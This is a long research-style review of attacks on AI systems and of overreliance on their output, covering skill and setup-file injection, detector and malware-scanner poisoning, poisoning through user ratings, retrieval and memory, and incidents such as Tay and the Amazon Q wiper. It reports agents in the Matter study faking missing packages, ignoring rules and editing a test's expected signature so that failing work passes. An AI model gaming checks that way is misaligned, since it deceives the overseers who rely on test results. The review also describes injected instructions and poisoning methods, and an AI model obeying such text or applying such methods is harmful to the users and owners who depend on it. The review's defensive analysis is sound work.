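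Skill files give attackers the same opportunity. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes malicious skills that steer an agent's choice of packages, so the attacker need not wait for the model to make an exploitable mistake. A developer who installs a skill for one purpose may not realize that it can affect every package the agent selects.

Ordinary setup instructions can have this effect too. When a user asks an agent to set up a project, the agent reads the documentation and installs what it lists. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that agents do this without questioning a package's name, source or version, even though the same models detected the attack when asked about it. Similarly, most of the security specialists who used a poisoned coding assistant knew about the flaws they let through.

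Attacks through rule files, skills and setup instructions require the attacker to get text into something the agent will read, while registering a package name that a model has invented does not. Inserting that text may be easy in an open project that accepts contributions from strangers, and much harder inside a company that reviews every change.

### Errors passed from model to software

A person who reads a model's answer may notice that it sounds odd, but software that receives the answer usually checks only its form. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to close the accounts of customers who have asked to leave. The model writes a database command that selects everyone who has ever contacted the cancellations team, including those who decided to stay. The database confirms that the command is valid and that the assistant has permission to run it, then closes 412 accounts and returns that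 number. A second model then reports that 412 customers have left.

Each component worked as designed. The database received a command without any record of how the first model had interpreted the request. The second model received a figure from the database, and people normally have good reason to believe such figures. The first model's guess then appeared in the report as a number, with no sign that it was a guess. This failure can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could cause the same damage by planting an instruction in a customer's email.

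*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats these failures as problems of provenance and authority. Text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous when the model has the ability to change a database. Each transfer between components can also remove information about where a statement came from. A program that receives only the finished command, for example, can't block it on the grounds that part of it came from a stranger's email.

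*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a small controlled study at Uppsala University, found that checks by additional models do not necessarily stop an error. The agents had to prepare software projects so that their tests would run. Matter built four projects that each needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain, for example because it was on a company's private network. An honest agent would have reported that it could not finish. The tests could pass only if the agent made a fake replacement or changed the tests, so a pass proved that it had cheated.

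Matter tested two existing systems, Repo2Run and SetupX. Repo2Run marks a project as ready once its testing tool can find and load the tests, even if they would fail when run. In SetupX, one model inspects the project during the work, another later checks the result for faults, and a third judges whether those faults are real. Agents in both systems usually wrote a fake package, and both systems still marked most of these runs as successful.

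In a controlled comparison with SetupX and the model Qwen3.5 Plus, the agent faked the package in all 16 runs without a rule against it. Matter then added a rule that prohibited replacements and required the agent to report the problem, but the agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. Putting the rule in the project's documentation had less effect. The agent faked the package in 21 of 24 runs with the rule there and in all 24 without it, and many agents never opened the file.

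An agent can make an error and also change the test that should catch it, as happened in one trial with a modified real project. The software had to verify a signature on incoming messages with a secret key that was not available. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a replacement package that supplied the invented key and changed the expected signature in the test to match. Anyone who looked only at the test result would have concluded that the security check worked. In three other modified projects, where the missing part was available from a public source, the agent found and restored it correctly.

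A successful test is good evidence only if the agent being checked has not influenced it. In SetupX, the evidence came from the agent whose work the other models were reviewing, so the extra models added less protection than their number suggests.

The study is a student report with a few dozen controlled runs on projects designed to be impossible, so its figures are not error rates for ordinary software work. They also depend heavily on how the system treats an agent that cannot finish. Matter built a simpler system with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, and neither of the two models tested in it cheated in any of the 16 runs. None of Matter's experiments included an attacker. An attacker who could make a needed package unavailable might get the agent to write a fake one, but would still have to predict what the agent would write and find a way to exploit it.

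Ordinary projects also show a gap between what one program reports and what the next one needs. Matter cites research on SetupX in which 90% of a set of projects passed an automatic inspection that looked for missing packages without running the code. When the researchers loaded the packages, only 38% of the projects passed. A deployment tool that accepted the inspection result would have treated more than half of the projects as ready when they were not.

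## Experiments on degrading a model over time

An attacker who publishes a fake package needs only one useful mistake from an assistant. To do lasting damage, the attacker needs access to material the system reuses, such as its retraining data, its users' ratings, or the notes and documents it consults. The public can sometimes supply this material, as it did for Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the malware-sharing service VirusTotal and Gmail's spam filter. Researchers have tested attacks through each kind of material, but few have followed a model through more than one round of training.

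### Poisoning a detector week by week

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes an attack on a detector that looks for unusual volumes of traffic on the main links of an internet provider's network. The detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a dataset. It learned these patterns from a week of traffic and raised an alarm when later traffic departed too far from them.

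The attacker wants to send a flood of traffic across the network without triggering the detector. During the week before the flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route, adding most of it when the route is already busy. Traffic on that route then varies more widely, the detector learns that wide variation is normal there, and the flood no longer stands out. The attacker needs control of a router or some customers' machines at one site, but no access to the detector.

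Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with traffic from Abilene, an American research network. Before poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After a week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. A hypothetical attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link would have raised the miss rate only to 38%, so limited knowledge was not much of an obstacle. With 20% chaff, the detector was little better than guesswork at telling floods from normal traffic at any alarm threshold. An earlier summary, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported that 4% extra traffic was enough to double the miss rate.

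The provider retrains the detector every week and leaves out traffic that the previous version flagged. An attacker can therefore start with a little chaff and add more each week, so that each version of the detector accepts the data that corrupts the next. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the "Boiling Frog" attack. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%, but it also rejected much more of the chaff at first.

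Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, close to the 18% an attacker needs for the same result in a single week. The slow attack saves little traffic, but it is harder to notice. On the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. The damage would probably not last long after the attacker stopped, because each version of the detector learned only from the previous week's traffic, but Rubinstein and colleagues did not measure recovery.

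They also ran the slow attack on simulated traffic, because the six months of real data changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week even without an attacker. The experiment shows that slow poisoning can defeat this detector under steady conditions, where it ought to do well, but not how easily an owner would notice the attack among ordinary changes.

Newer detectors may be harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural networks that monitor industrial control systems were more robust to poisoning than detectors in other fields.

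### Corrupting the examples a detector keeps

A neural network that trains only on new examples tends to lose what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to store a small share of the old examples and mix them into every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on a detector for recognising normal network traffic and seven kinds of attack. The detector learned the eight classes in four batches. With 10% of each class's training records stored, it classified 99.94% of test records correctly by the end.

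The researchers then let an imaginary attacker edit the stored records but not the model. In one attack, the attacker mislabelled every stored record. In the other, the attacker planted a backdoor by changing the time between packets in some records to a fixed pattern and labelling those records normal. The table also includes a detector trained with no stored records and no attacker. Macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, is an average score across the classes, so a rare type of attack counts as much as normal traffic.

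| Condition | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored records intact | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| Wrong label on every stored record | 0.53% | 0.207 |
| No stored records, no attacker | 0.52% | 0.001 |
| Backdoor, store holding 1% of each class | 99.92% | 0.968 |
| Backdoor, store holding 10% of each class | 97.76% | 0.893 |

The wrong labels disabled the detector even when the store held only 1% of each class's training records. The attacker mislabelled every record in the store, so the result does not mean that corrupting 1% of a store is enough. Ariffin and colleagues describe a single corruption as enough to disable the detector, but in their experiment the attacker had continuing access and repeated the mislabelling each time the system rebuilt its store.

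The backdoor was much harder to see. In six of the nine estimates, attack traffic with the chosen timing passed as normal 95% to 100% of the time. The other three estimates were above 100%, which is impossible. The researchers traced this to their counting method, so the exact rate is uncertain. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that required poisoning far less data, only 0.001% of the training set, and left the detector's performance on clean traffic almost normal.

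A backdoor of this kind breaches the model's integrity but causes little erosion, because the detector still performs well in ordinary use. An attacker would use the backdoor to get past the detector, or use wrong labels to make the owner lose confidence in it.

### Sending files to a malware scanner

Many malware scanners retrain on files from sources that anyone can contribute to, so an attacker can tamper with their training data without a break-in. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) added material from harmless programs to working malware to make it look less suspicious. They then put the altered files into a scanner's training data with the label "harmless".

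The most damaging set of files made up 2.85% of the training data and cut the share of malware that the scanner caught from 94.7% to 86.0%, so the scanner missed about 2.6 times as much as before. Larger sets, of up to 6.73%, did less harm because they contained more heavily altered files. The researchers suggest that lightly altered malware lies closer to the boundary between the two classes and so moves it more.

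Performance stayed stable when the altered files had the correct label. The attack therefore depends on the owner mislabelling the altered files, which the attacker can encourage but not control.

Resetting the scanner's threshold with trustworthy data might also recover much of the loss without retraining. The threshold, the score above which the scanner called a file malicious, had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. But the poisoned scanner still ranked files from safe to dangerous almost as well as the clean one. Both scored 0.992 on a standard measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect.

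Dolejš and colleagues tested only one round of poisoning, although a real scanner retrains repeatedly. This gap is common. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research, and *Online AutoML* (2026) still describes the poisoning of systems that learn continuously as sparsely studied. Most of the evidence for the long decline that "erosion" suggests comes from comparing a model before and after a single round of poisoning.

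### Voting for false answers

Chatbot companies often train their models on users' ratings. Users can approve or reject an answer but cannot write it, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction. It also gives evidence that the ratings of millions of other users may not cancel out a few hostile ones.

The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and say that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker approves the false answer whenever it appears and rejects the true one. When the company next trains the model on these ratings, the false answer becomes more likely, even for users who just ask what a wag is. The coin flip matters because the attacker cannot reward an answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives changes little.

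Hillel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with 2,000 simulated ratings, 200 of them hostile. In a two-option test, the model chose the false statement about wags 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, such as a stock market fall that never happened, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

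However, most people ask a chatbot open questions, and the planted facts mostly did not appear in answers to those, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were hostile. When half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, a share few attackers could supply to a company, the false content appeared in 16% of answers.

Insecure code was easier to plant than a new "fact" that the model knew to be false. The attacker rewarded code that connects to a financial service without verifying the server's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. After 200 hostile ratings, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew both ways of writing the code, so the ratings only had to change its preference.

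Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the effect of the hostile ones. With 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of two-option tests. Success depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings, not their share. If this holds for larger collections, a company with many users is less safe than it might assume. But the researchers did not test a greater dilution than one in a hundred, or a commercial system with its own filters. The training method also matters. Hillel and colleagues call KTO, the method used in the main experiments, comparable to DPO, a common alternative. But the reported effect with DPO was much lower, at 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers.

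The model's scores on a short general-knowledge exam stayed about the same, so an owner who monitored only those scores would have missed the attack. A planted behaviour becomes part of the model's parameters and reaches every user. It could persist until further training removes it, but the experiments did not test whether later honest ratings would remove it.

### False entries in memory and document collections

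An attacker can also affect future answers without changing the model's parameters. Suppose an assistant in an accounts department keeps notes between conversations. An attacker emails an invoice that lists a new bank account for a supplier, and the assistant saves the account number in a note. Two weeks later, an employee who hasn't seen the email asks where to pay the supplier. The software finds the note and adds it to the model's prompt, and the model repeats the attacker's account number. The note remains until someone deletes it, and by then the assistant may have copied the number into other notes.

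A collection of documents has the same weakness, and very few false documents can be enough to exploit it. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues chose a set of questions and a false answer to each, then wrote five texts per question. One part of each text made the search software likely to retrieve it, and the other led the model to the false answer. When they added these texts to collections of millions, the model gave the false answer about 90% of the time. An attacker needs only to get text into the collection, which is easy if it includes public web pages that anyone can edit. The collection's size gives little protection because the search software selects only the few texts closest to the question.

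It is debatable whether this counts as erosion of the model. Natanzi and Tang treat retrieval and memory as a separate stage from training, with separate defences, and argue that "poisoning" means little until one knows what the attacker has poisoned. An unauthorised entry in stored memory breaches integrity even if the parameters are unchanged, but whether it also erodes the model depends on the damage. An entry with one false bank account is targeted fraud, while hundreds of bad entries that make an assistant unreliable on everyday questions would be erosion.

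In that case the system has eroded rather than the model, which would work as well as ever with a clean collection of notes. Retraining the model or replacing it with a newer one would not fix the problem if the old notes were kept. Tests of the model by itself would also miss the damage, because they leave out the corrupted notes.

### Flooding reviewers with false alarms

MITRE's catalogue includes "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data" (AML.T0046), an attack that need not change the model, its data or its memory. The attacker sends data that causes extra detections, and analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. Chaff had the opposite effect in Rubinstein and colleagues' experiments, where it made the detector raise fewer alarms. MITRE also describes a version for agents, in which the attacker causes a stream of minor events or actions that a person has to review.

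Suppose a security team receives 200 alerts a day, of which 10 are genuine, and has time to examine 250. An attacker who triggers 800 false alerts raises the total to 1,000. If the team cannot tell the alerts apart without examining them, it finds an average of 2.5 of the 10 genuine ones. If it tries to examine them all, each alert gets a quarter of the time a full examination takes. The detector's score on its usual test data would not change, but the team and the detector together would catch far less.

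The attacker only needs to be able to send inputs. The harm ends when the flood of inputs stops, unless the team has responded by raising the alarm threshold or turning off the detector. Besides wasting time, a flood of approval requests could lead a reviewer who has approved 200 trivial actions to approve a harmful one out of habit.

MITRE grades this technique "Feasible", below "Demonstrated" and "Realized", so its catalogue does not record attackers using it. The entry gives no figures for the time lost. The case for taking the technique seriously rests on the arithmetic and on evidence that hurried people correct fewer errors.

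### Damage without an attacker

Models also get worse by accident. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. The later models got worse, a decline the researchers call model collapse.

Rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears on one page in 1,000. If a model reproduces it at the same rate and writes 1,000 pages to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, the successor cannot learn the fact from those pages, and neither can any later model in the chain. Common facts survive because they appear many times in every sample.

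Keeping original data limits the loss. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that the experiments in which models collapsed had usually replaced old data with new, whereas in practice data tends to accumulate. In a simple statistical model, they showed that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times the original after ten. If each generation's data is added to everything that came before, the error is multiplied by

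1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

after n generations. This comes to 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds about 1.64. They also found that language models avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

Keeping old data also slows poisoning, but the store is itself a target, as it was in Ariffin and colleagues' experiments.

Users can also damage a model without meaning to. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A hostile campaign to upvote flattering answers might have looked much the same.

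### Telling an attack from an accident

Ariffin and colleagues' results show that an accuracy figure is little help in identifying its cause. The detector with mislabelled records scored 0.53%, and the one that had only forgotten its earlier training scored 0.52%. The last batch of classes made up 0.52% of the test records, so both detectors had apparently kept little beyond what they learned last.

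Their macro-F1 scores did differ, at 0.207 and 0.001. The detector that had forgotten put nearly everything into one of the newest classes, while the attacked one probably still recognised the newest classes but confused the older ones with each other. A more detailed measure can therefore show that two models failed in different ways, but it cannot show that somebody caused the failure on purpose, because a software bug that scrambled the same labels would have had the same effect as the attack.

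Accuracy can also hide a serious decline. Ariffin and colleagues repeated the test without stored records, this time with normal traffic in every batch, as in a real network. The detector finished with 77% accuracy, but 77% of the test records were normal traffic, so a program that labelled everything normal would have scored about the same. The researchers did not repeat their attacks under these more realistic conditions.

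Some performance measures improve during an attack. The poisoned scanner in Dolejš and colleagues' experiment missed more malware, but it wrongly flagged only 0.9% of harmless files, down from 3.2%. Users notice false alarms at once but may never learn about missed malware, so they might well have thought the scanner had improved.

The usual response to drift can also help an attacker. Malware changes over time, so some companies use a second program to pick out the most unusual new files, have people check them, and retrain the scanner on them. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests an attack on this process. The attacker submits harmless files containing a hidden pattern, which reviewers correctly label harmless, and the scanner learns to associate the pattern with safety. The attacker then adds the same pattern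 to malware.

The poisoning helped the attack less than its success rates suggest, because malware with the pattern could evade the scanner without any poisoning. In one test with Android apps, such malware evaded the scanner 72% of the time before poisoning and 88% after the scanner had trained on 4,000 poisoned files. Using more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less effective, because the program that looks for unusual files learned to treat the pattern as unusual. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every new file in the retraining set came from the attacker, which would rarely be true in practice.

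An owner who suspects a data source can retrain the model without it and compare the results. If performance recovers, that source probably caused the decline, but the test cannot distinguish a careless supplier from a hostile one.

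## Incidents, usage records and surveys

Experiments show that attacks on trust and on models can work, but not how often anyone carries them out. Evidence of how often they happen comes from incident records, companies' data on how people use their products, and surveys. This evidence is weakest for the erosion of model integrity.

### Attempts to degrade a model in service

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated a campaign to send it racist and abusive messages. According to MITRE, they used a "repeat after me" command that made the bot echo whatever they typed. Repeating insults on command did not necessarily mean the bot had got worse, but Tay also began to use such language unprompted with people who had no part in the campaign. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours and apologised.

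Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the clearest public case of erosion of model integrity, although its decline took hours rather than months. The attackers wanted to deface the bot, so embarrassing Microsoft was probably their aim. Nobody depended on Tay for work, so its withdrawal did not leave staff with extra tasks to do by hand.

The 2020 VirusTotal case affected a shared dataset. Security companies use VirusTotal to exchange suspicious files, and researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had used a tool called metame to generate many variants of a sample from that family, and had uploaded them within a short time. Most of the variants would not run, yet several companies began to classify them as ransomware. MITRE concludes that the files poisoned the data that detectors use to recognise this family, but it gives no figures for any detector's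 performance before or after, and does not say how long the wrong labels lasted or what the uploader wanted. The uploader may have wanted to reduce confidence in the detectors, but could equally have been testing a tool.

Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse of its services, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. They marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Bursztein did not report a lasting decline in the filter's performance. Spammers gain nothing if people stop trusting Gmail and leave, so any loss of trust would have been a side effect.

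The ATLAS case records contain few other examples of erosion. Of the first 23, four list the technique AML.T0031, MITRE's entry for erosion of model integrity, and the VirusTotal case is not among them. Tay is the only one of the four in which a model in public use actually got worse over time:

| Case listing AML.T0031 | What happened | Evidence of erosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, 2016 | Users taught a public chatbot abusive language | The chatbot got worse and Microsoft withdrew it |
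| Translation services, 2020 | Berkeley researchers found inputs that made commercial translators drop sentences or produce vulgar text | None, but such errors could reduce users' trust |
| Clearview AI, 2020 | An outside researcher got into the face-recognition company's code and stored data | None, but an attacker could have tampered with later versions |
| PoisonGPT | Researchers edited an open model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon | None in a working product, but users could have lost trust |

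The PoisonGPT researchers uploaded their model under the original's name with one letter missing. Its accuracy on a test of toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1%, so an owner who relied on that test would not have noticed the change.

Of these 23 records, only Tay supports MITRE's grade of "Realized" for erosion. None describes a hidden campaign that wore down an organisation's confidence in a useful model over weeks or months.

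### A wrong answer with no attacker

Overreliance is much better documented, partly because it needs no attacker. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

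The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt could therefore have checked the answer, and on a strict reading of the definition overrelied on the chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. This seems right, and it shows that users can overrely on a chatbot without being at fault. Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own policy before any customer saw them.

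An attacker could have exploited the same kind of trust. The customer in this case lost little and could sue an identifiable company, whereas someone who follows a criminal's instructions usually loses more and has no such company to sue.

### Attacks that people have used

Some of the largest recorded losses occurred when organisations acted on the output of face-recognition systems. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. The state relied on the company ID.me to verify identities by comparing driving licence photographs with selfies. The man forged licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then took each selfie in the matching wig. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid him at least $3.4 million, according to MITRE.

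The software correctly matched the two faces, but the match was wrongly taken to mean that the man was the person named on the licence. Checking the licence against the state's own records, or looking for the same face across several claims, might have exposed him. In a similar fraud in Shanghai, two people used altered phones to feed a tax office's face-recognition system videos made from still photographs. They then sent false invoices through the tax system and collected $77 million. Neither fraud required training a model or tampering with one.

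More recent attackers have exploited trust in chatbots. In December 2025 the security company Huntress described an infection that began when someone searched the web for a way to free disk space on a Mac. Prominent results linked to shared conversations on the real ChatGPT and Grok websites, in which the assistant appeared to give helpful instructions. One step was to paste a command into the Mac's terminal, and the command installed software that steals passwords. The attackers had created the conversations and published them through the sharing feature.

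Checking the web address would not have protected a victim, because the site really did belong to OpenAI or xAI and only the advice was false. Someone who can read terminal commands might have noticed the danger, but people who ask how to free disk space often can't read them.

Ordinary businesses also try to influence assistants. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that over 60 days it had found more than 50 prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, written to plant favourable statements in assistants' memory. Many were hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, the company could benefit months later when the user asked for a recommendation. The figures cover only attempts and do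 not measure how many users received biased advice or acted on it.

Two other attacks from 2025 failed. In June, the security company Check Point found malware containing a message to any language model that might analyse it. The message told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had detected no malware. An analyst who trusted that report would have let the file through, but the message did not work on any of the models Check Point tested. The malware also seemed unfinished, since it collected files without sending them anywhere.

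In July an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The code was meant to start an agent with instructions to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. Its settings would have let the agent use any tool without the user's approval, removing a step that might have prevented the damage. Amazon released the altered extension on 17 July, acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had replaced the extension by 25 July. An error in the attacker's code prevented it from running. The incident was more a case of compromised model integrity than of overreliance, because users received an assistant with unauthorised instructions and had no output to judge.

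An attacker can earn trust before abusing it. MITRE describes one who published a working tool that let agents send email through the Postmark service, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly copied every message to the attacker. Similarly, in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had seen an adviser give four right answers were more likely to accept a false one.

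### Counting incidents

Individual cases show that attacks happen, but not which problems are most common. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list is the most ambitious attempt to find out. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, its co-chair Steve Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs. Software classifiers then identified 6,639 records, or 86%, with enough detail to sort.

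OWASP gave practitioners' votes three times the weight of these data. Its project leaders reasoned that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that a large gap between votes and incidents should be able to change an entry's rank. The gap was largest for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the votes but near the top in the incident data. Invicti calls the resulting rise of two places "probably still conservative".

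Invicti's explanation is that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models before programs acted on their output. Advait Patel, an engineer who works on another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that votes reflect what practitioners worry about and work on, while incident data show what has caused harm. Both explanations are plausible, but only the first implies that the voters are wrong. Security specialists may reasonably give a low rank to a fault that often involves no attacker.

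The incident data have a similar limit, because a misinformation incident can be an attack, like the shared chatbot conversations, or an accident, like Air Canada's. The high ranking is therefore good evidence that wrong outputs often cause recorded harm, but weak evidence that attackers often exploit them. Vulnerability databases also list flaws that researchers have found, whether or not anyone has exploited them. And wrong answers may be easier to notice and report than other failures, since an absurd chatbot reply can become a news story while a spam filter's slow decline rarely does.

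None of these records includes the number of times people used AI without trouble. Counts of recorded problems can help compare one kind of problem with another, but without that number they cannot give the probability that a particular output is wrong or hostile.

### What approval rates mean

Coding agents often ask permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Users may have approved requests without reading them, but most of the requests may also have deserved approval.

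Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them harmful, and its user refuses 70. The approval rate is 93% whether the user refused all the harmful requests and made no mistakes, or refused requests at random and approved about 65 harmful ones. We can infer from a 93% approval rate that the user approved something harmful only if more than 7% of the requests were harmful, because harmful requests would then outnumber refusals. Even then, approval would count as overreliance only if the user could feasibly have spotted the problem.

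A user may also check the work later. A programmer who lets an agent edit ten files can read the changes afterwards, run tests and restore the old version if something is wrong, so quick approval may be sensible. Quickly approving a command that sends passwords to a stranger is much riskier, because the user can't undo it later. An overall approval rate combines both kinds of request.

Other data from Anthropic suggest that experienced users supervise agents differently. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. But they may also give the agent longer or harder tasks that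 need more correction, so the figures do not prove that they supervise it better.

A small demonstration in January 2026 avoided some of this ambiguity because every acceptance was a mistake. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, published a poisoned skill in a public registry for the assistant now called OpenClaw. The skill made the assistant run a command that contacted O'Reilly's server. A real attacker could have delivered malware this way. MITRE records that 16 users downloaded and ran the skill within eight hours. This shows that real users will run an unknown skill soon after it appears, but the share who do so is unknown because nobody counted those who saw the skill and decided against it.

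### What security staff worry about

Surveys measure opinion, which can differ sharply from incidents and behaviour. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 209 security professionals by the technology publisher O'Reilly. It found that 49% worried about staff trusting unchecked AI output, the same share as worried about data leaking through commercial AI tools, while only 11% worried about prompt injection.

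These answers look more like OWASP's incident data than its votes:

| Risk | Practitioners' votes | Recorded incidents | Security professionals who worry about it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People or programs act on wrong output | Near the bottom | Near the top | 49% |
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 11% |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 49% and 11%. In a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points for the first figure and four for the second. Differences in the respondents and the questions probably matter more. OWASP's voters specialise in securing applications built on language models, where prompt injection is the central problem. A general security team sees colleagues paste chatbot answers into reports every day, but may never have seen an injected prompt. The questions also differ because OWASP's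 definition of misinformation includes wrong output that a program acts on without any employee involved.

The survey respondents' concerns may not reflect how often they encounter each threat. AI-written phishing was the most common attack, encountered by 55% of respondents in the past year, but only a quarter listed it among their main concerns. Mike Loukides, who wrote up the results for O'Reilly, suspects that this is because phishing is familiar, since staff are trained to deal with it and filters stop much of it. The 49% figure is therefore evidence that security staff regard unchecked output as a problem, but it doesn't measure how often their colleagues fail to check.

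### Are deliberate attacks rare?

Sceptics argue that researchers exaggerate the danger of attacks on models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) contends that most businesses do not immediately need "robust" models, which are trained to resist adversarial inputs. It argues that many attacks require knowledge or access that outsiders lack, and that simpler changes to the surrounding system can often prevent them. It also points to the shortage of real cases. A 2022 survey of poisoning research found no real-life examples, and a 2021 survey of attacks on recommendation systems documented no practical attacks outside the laboratory.

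Their cost calculation shows why frequency matters. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are hostile, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. If a hostile error costs the same as an ordinary one, and the cost of training is ignored, robustness pays only when

z < A × p

For a model that is 95% accurate, the acceptable loss of accuracy is 0.95 percentage points if 1% of inputs are hostile, and about 0.1 points if only one input in 1,000 is. Robust models often lose more than 0.95 points, and training them can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

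The result changes greatly if hostile errors cost more, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge they can. When each one costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same calculation gives

z < k × A × p ÷ (1 − p + k × p)

If one input in 1,000 is hostile and k = 100, the acceptable loss rises from 0.1 to 8.6 points. Rare attacks can therefore justify a considerable loss, although a safeguard outside the model that causes a smaller loss may still be better.

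The claim that attacks are rare also depends on what counts as an attack. Raff and colleagues describe Tay as the work of ordinary people, not an adversarial attack in the technical sense, in which an algorithm calculates the harmful input. Attacks outside the laboratory look rare under that narrow definition, but the owner of a model suffers the same damage whether the attacker used an algorithm or a simpler method. A broader definition includes Tay, the VirusTotal files and the attempts against Gmail, all of which became public before the 2022 survey.

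Others argue that the public record misses many attacks. OWASP makes this argument about prompt injection, which would have dropped out of its top ten if the ranking had relied on incident data alone. According to the OWASP report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, "the public count understates the risk" because security teams work hard to stop these attacks. Slow poisoning should be even harder to count, since its effects can look like ordinary drift. McAfee's researchers were helped by a careless VirusTotal uploader, whose variants all had the same compile time, the stamp showing when a program was built. A more careful attacker would have varied it. The public knows about the attempts against Gmail only because Google chose to disclose them.

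Many companies would also struggle to notice an attack. Raff and colleagues cite a study of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to making models robust. They argue from this that most companies are not equipped to build robust models. The finding also weakens their argument from the lack of reported incidents, because a company with no one who understands these attacks is unlikely to identify and report one.

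Still, unreported attacks alone cannot settle the dispute. A low count could reflect strong defences, poor detection or a lack of attackers, and OWASP's argument provides no way to tell these apart. Counts of attempts are more informative than counts of successes because they do not fall when defences improve. Few organisations publish them, though Google and Microsoft did. According to Markovic, Loukides also cites research in which roughly one résumé in 100 contained hidden text aimed at AI systems, but that research counted attempts and does not show whether any of these applicants got an interview.

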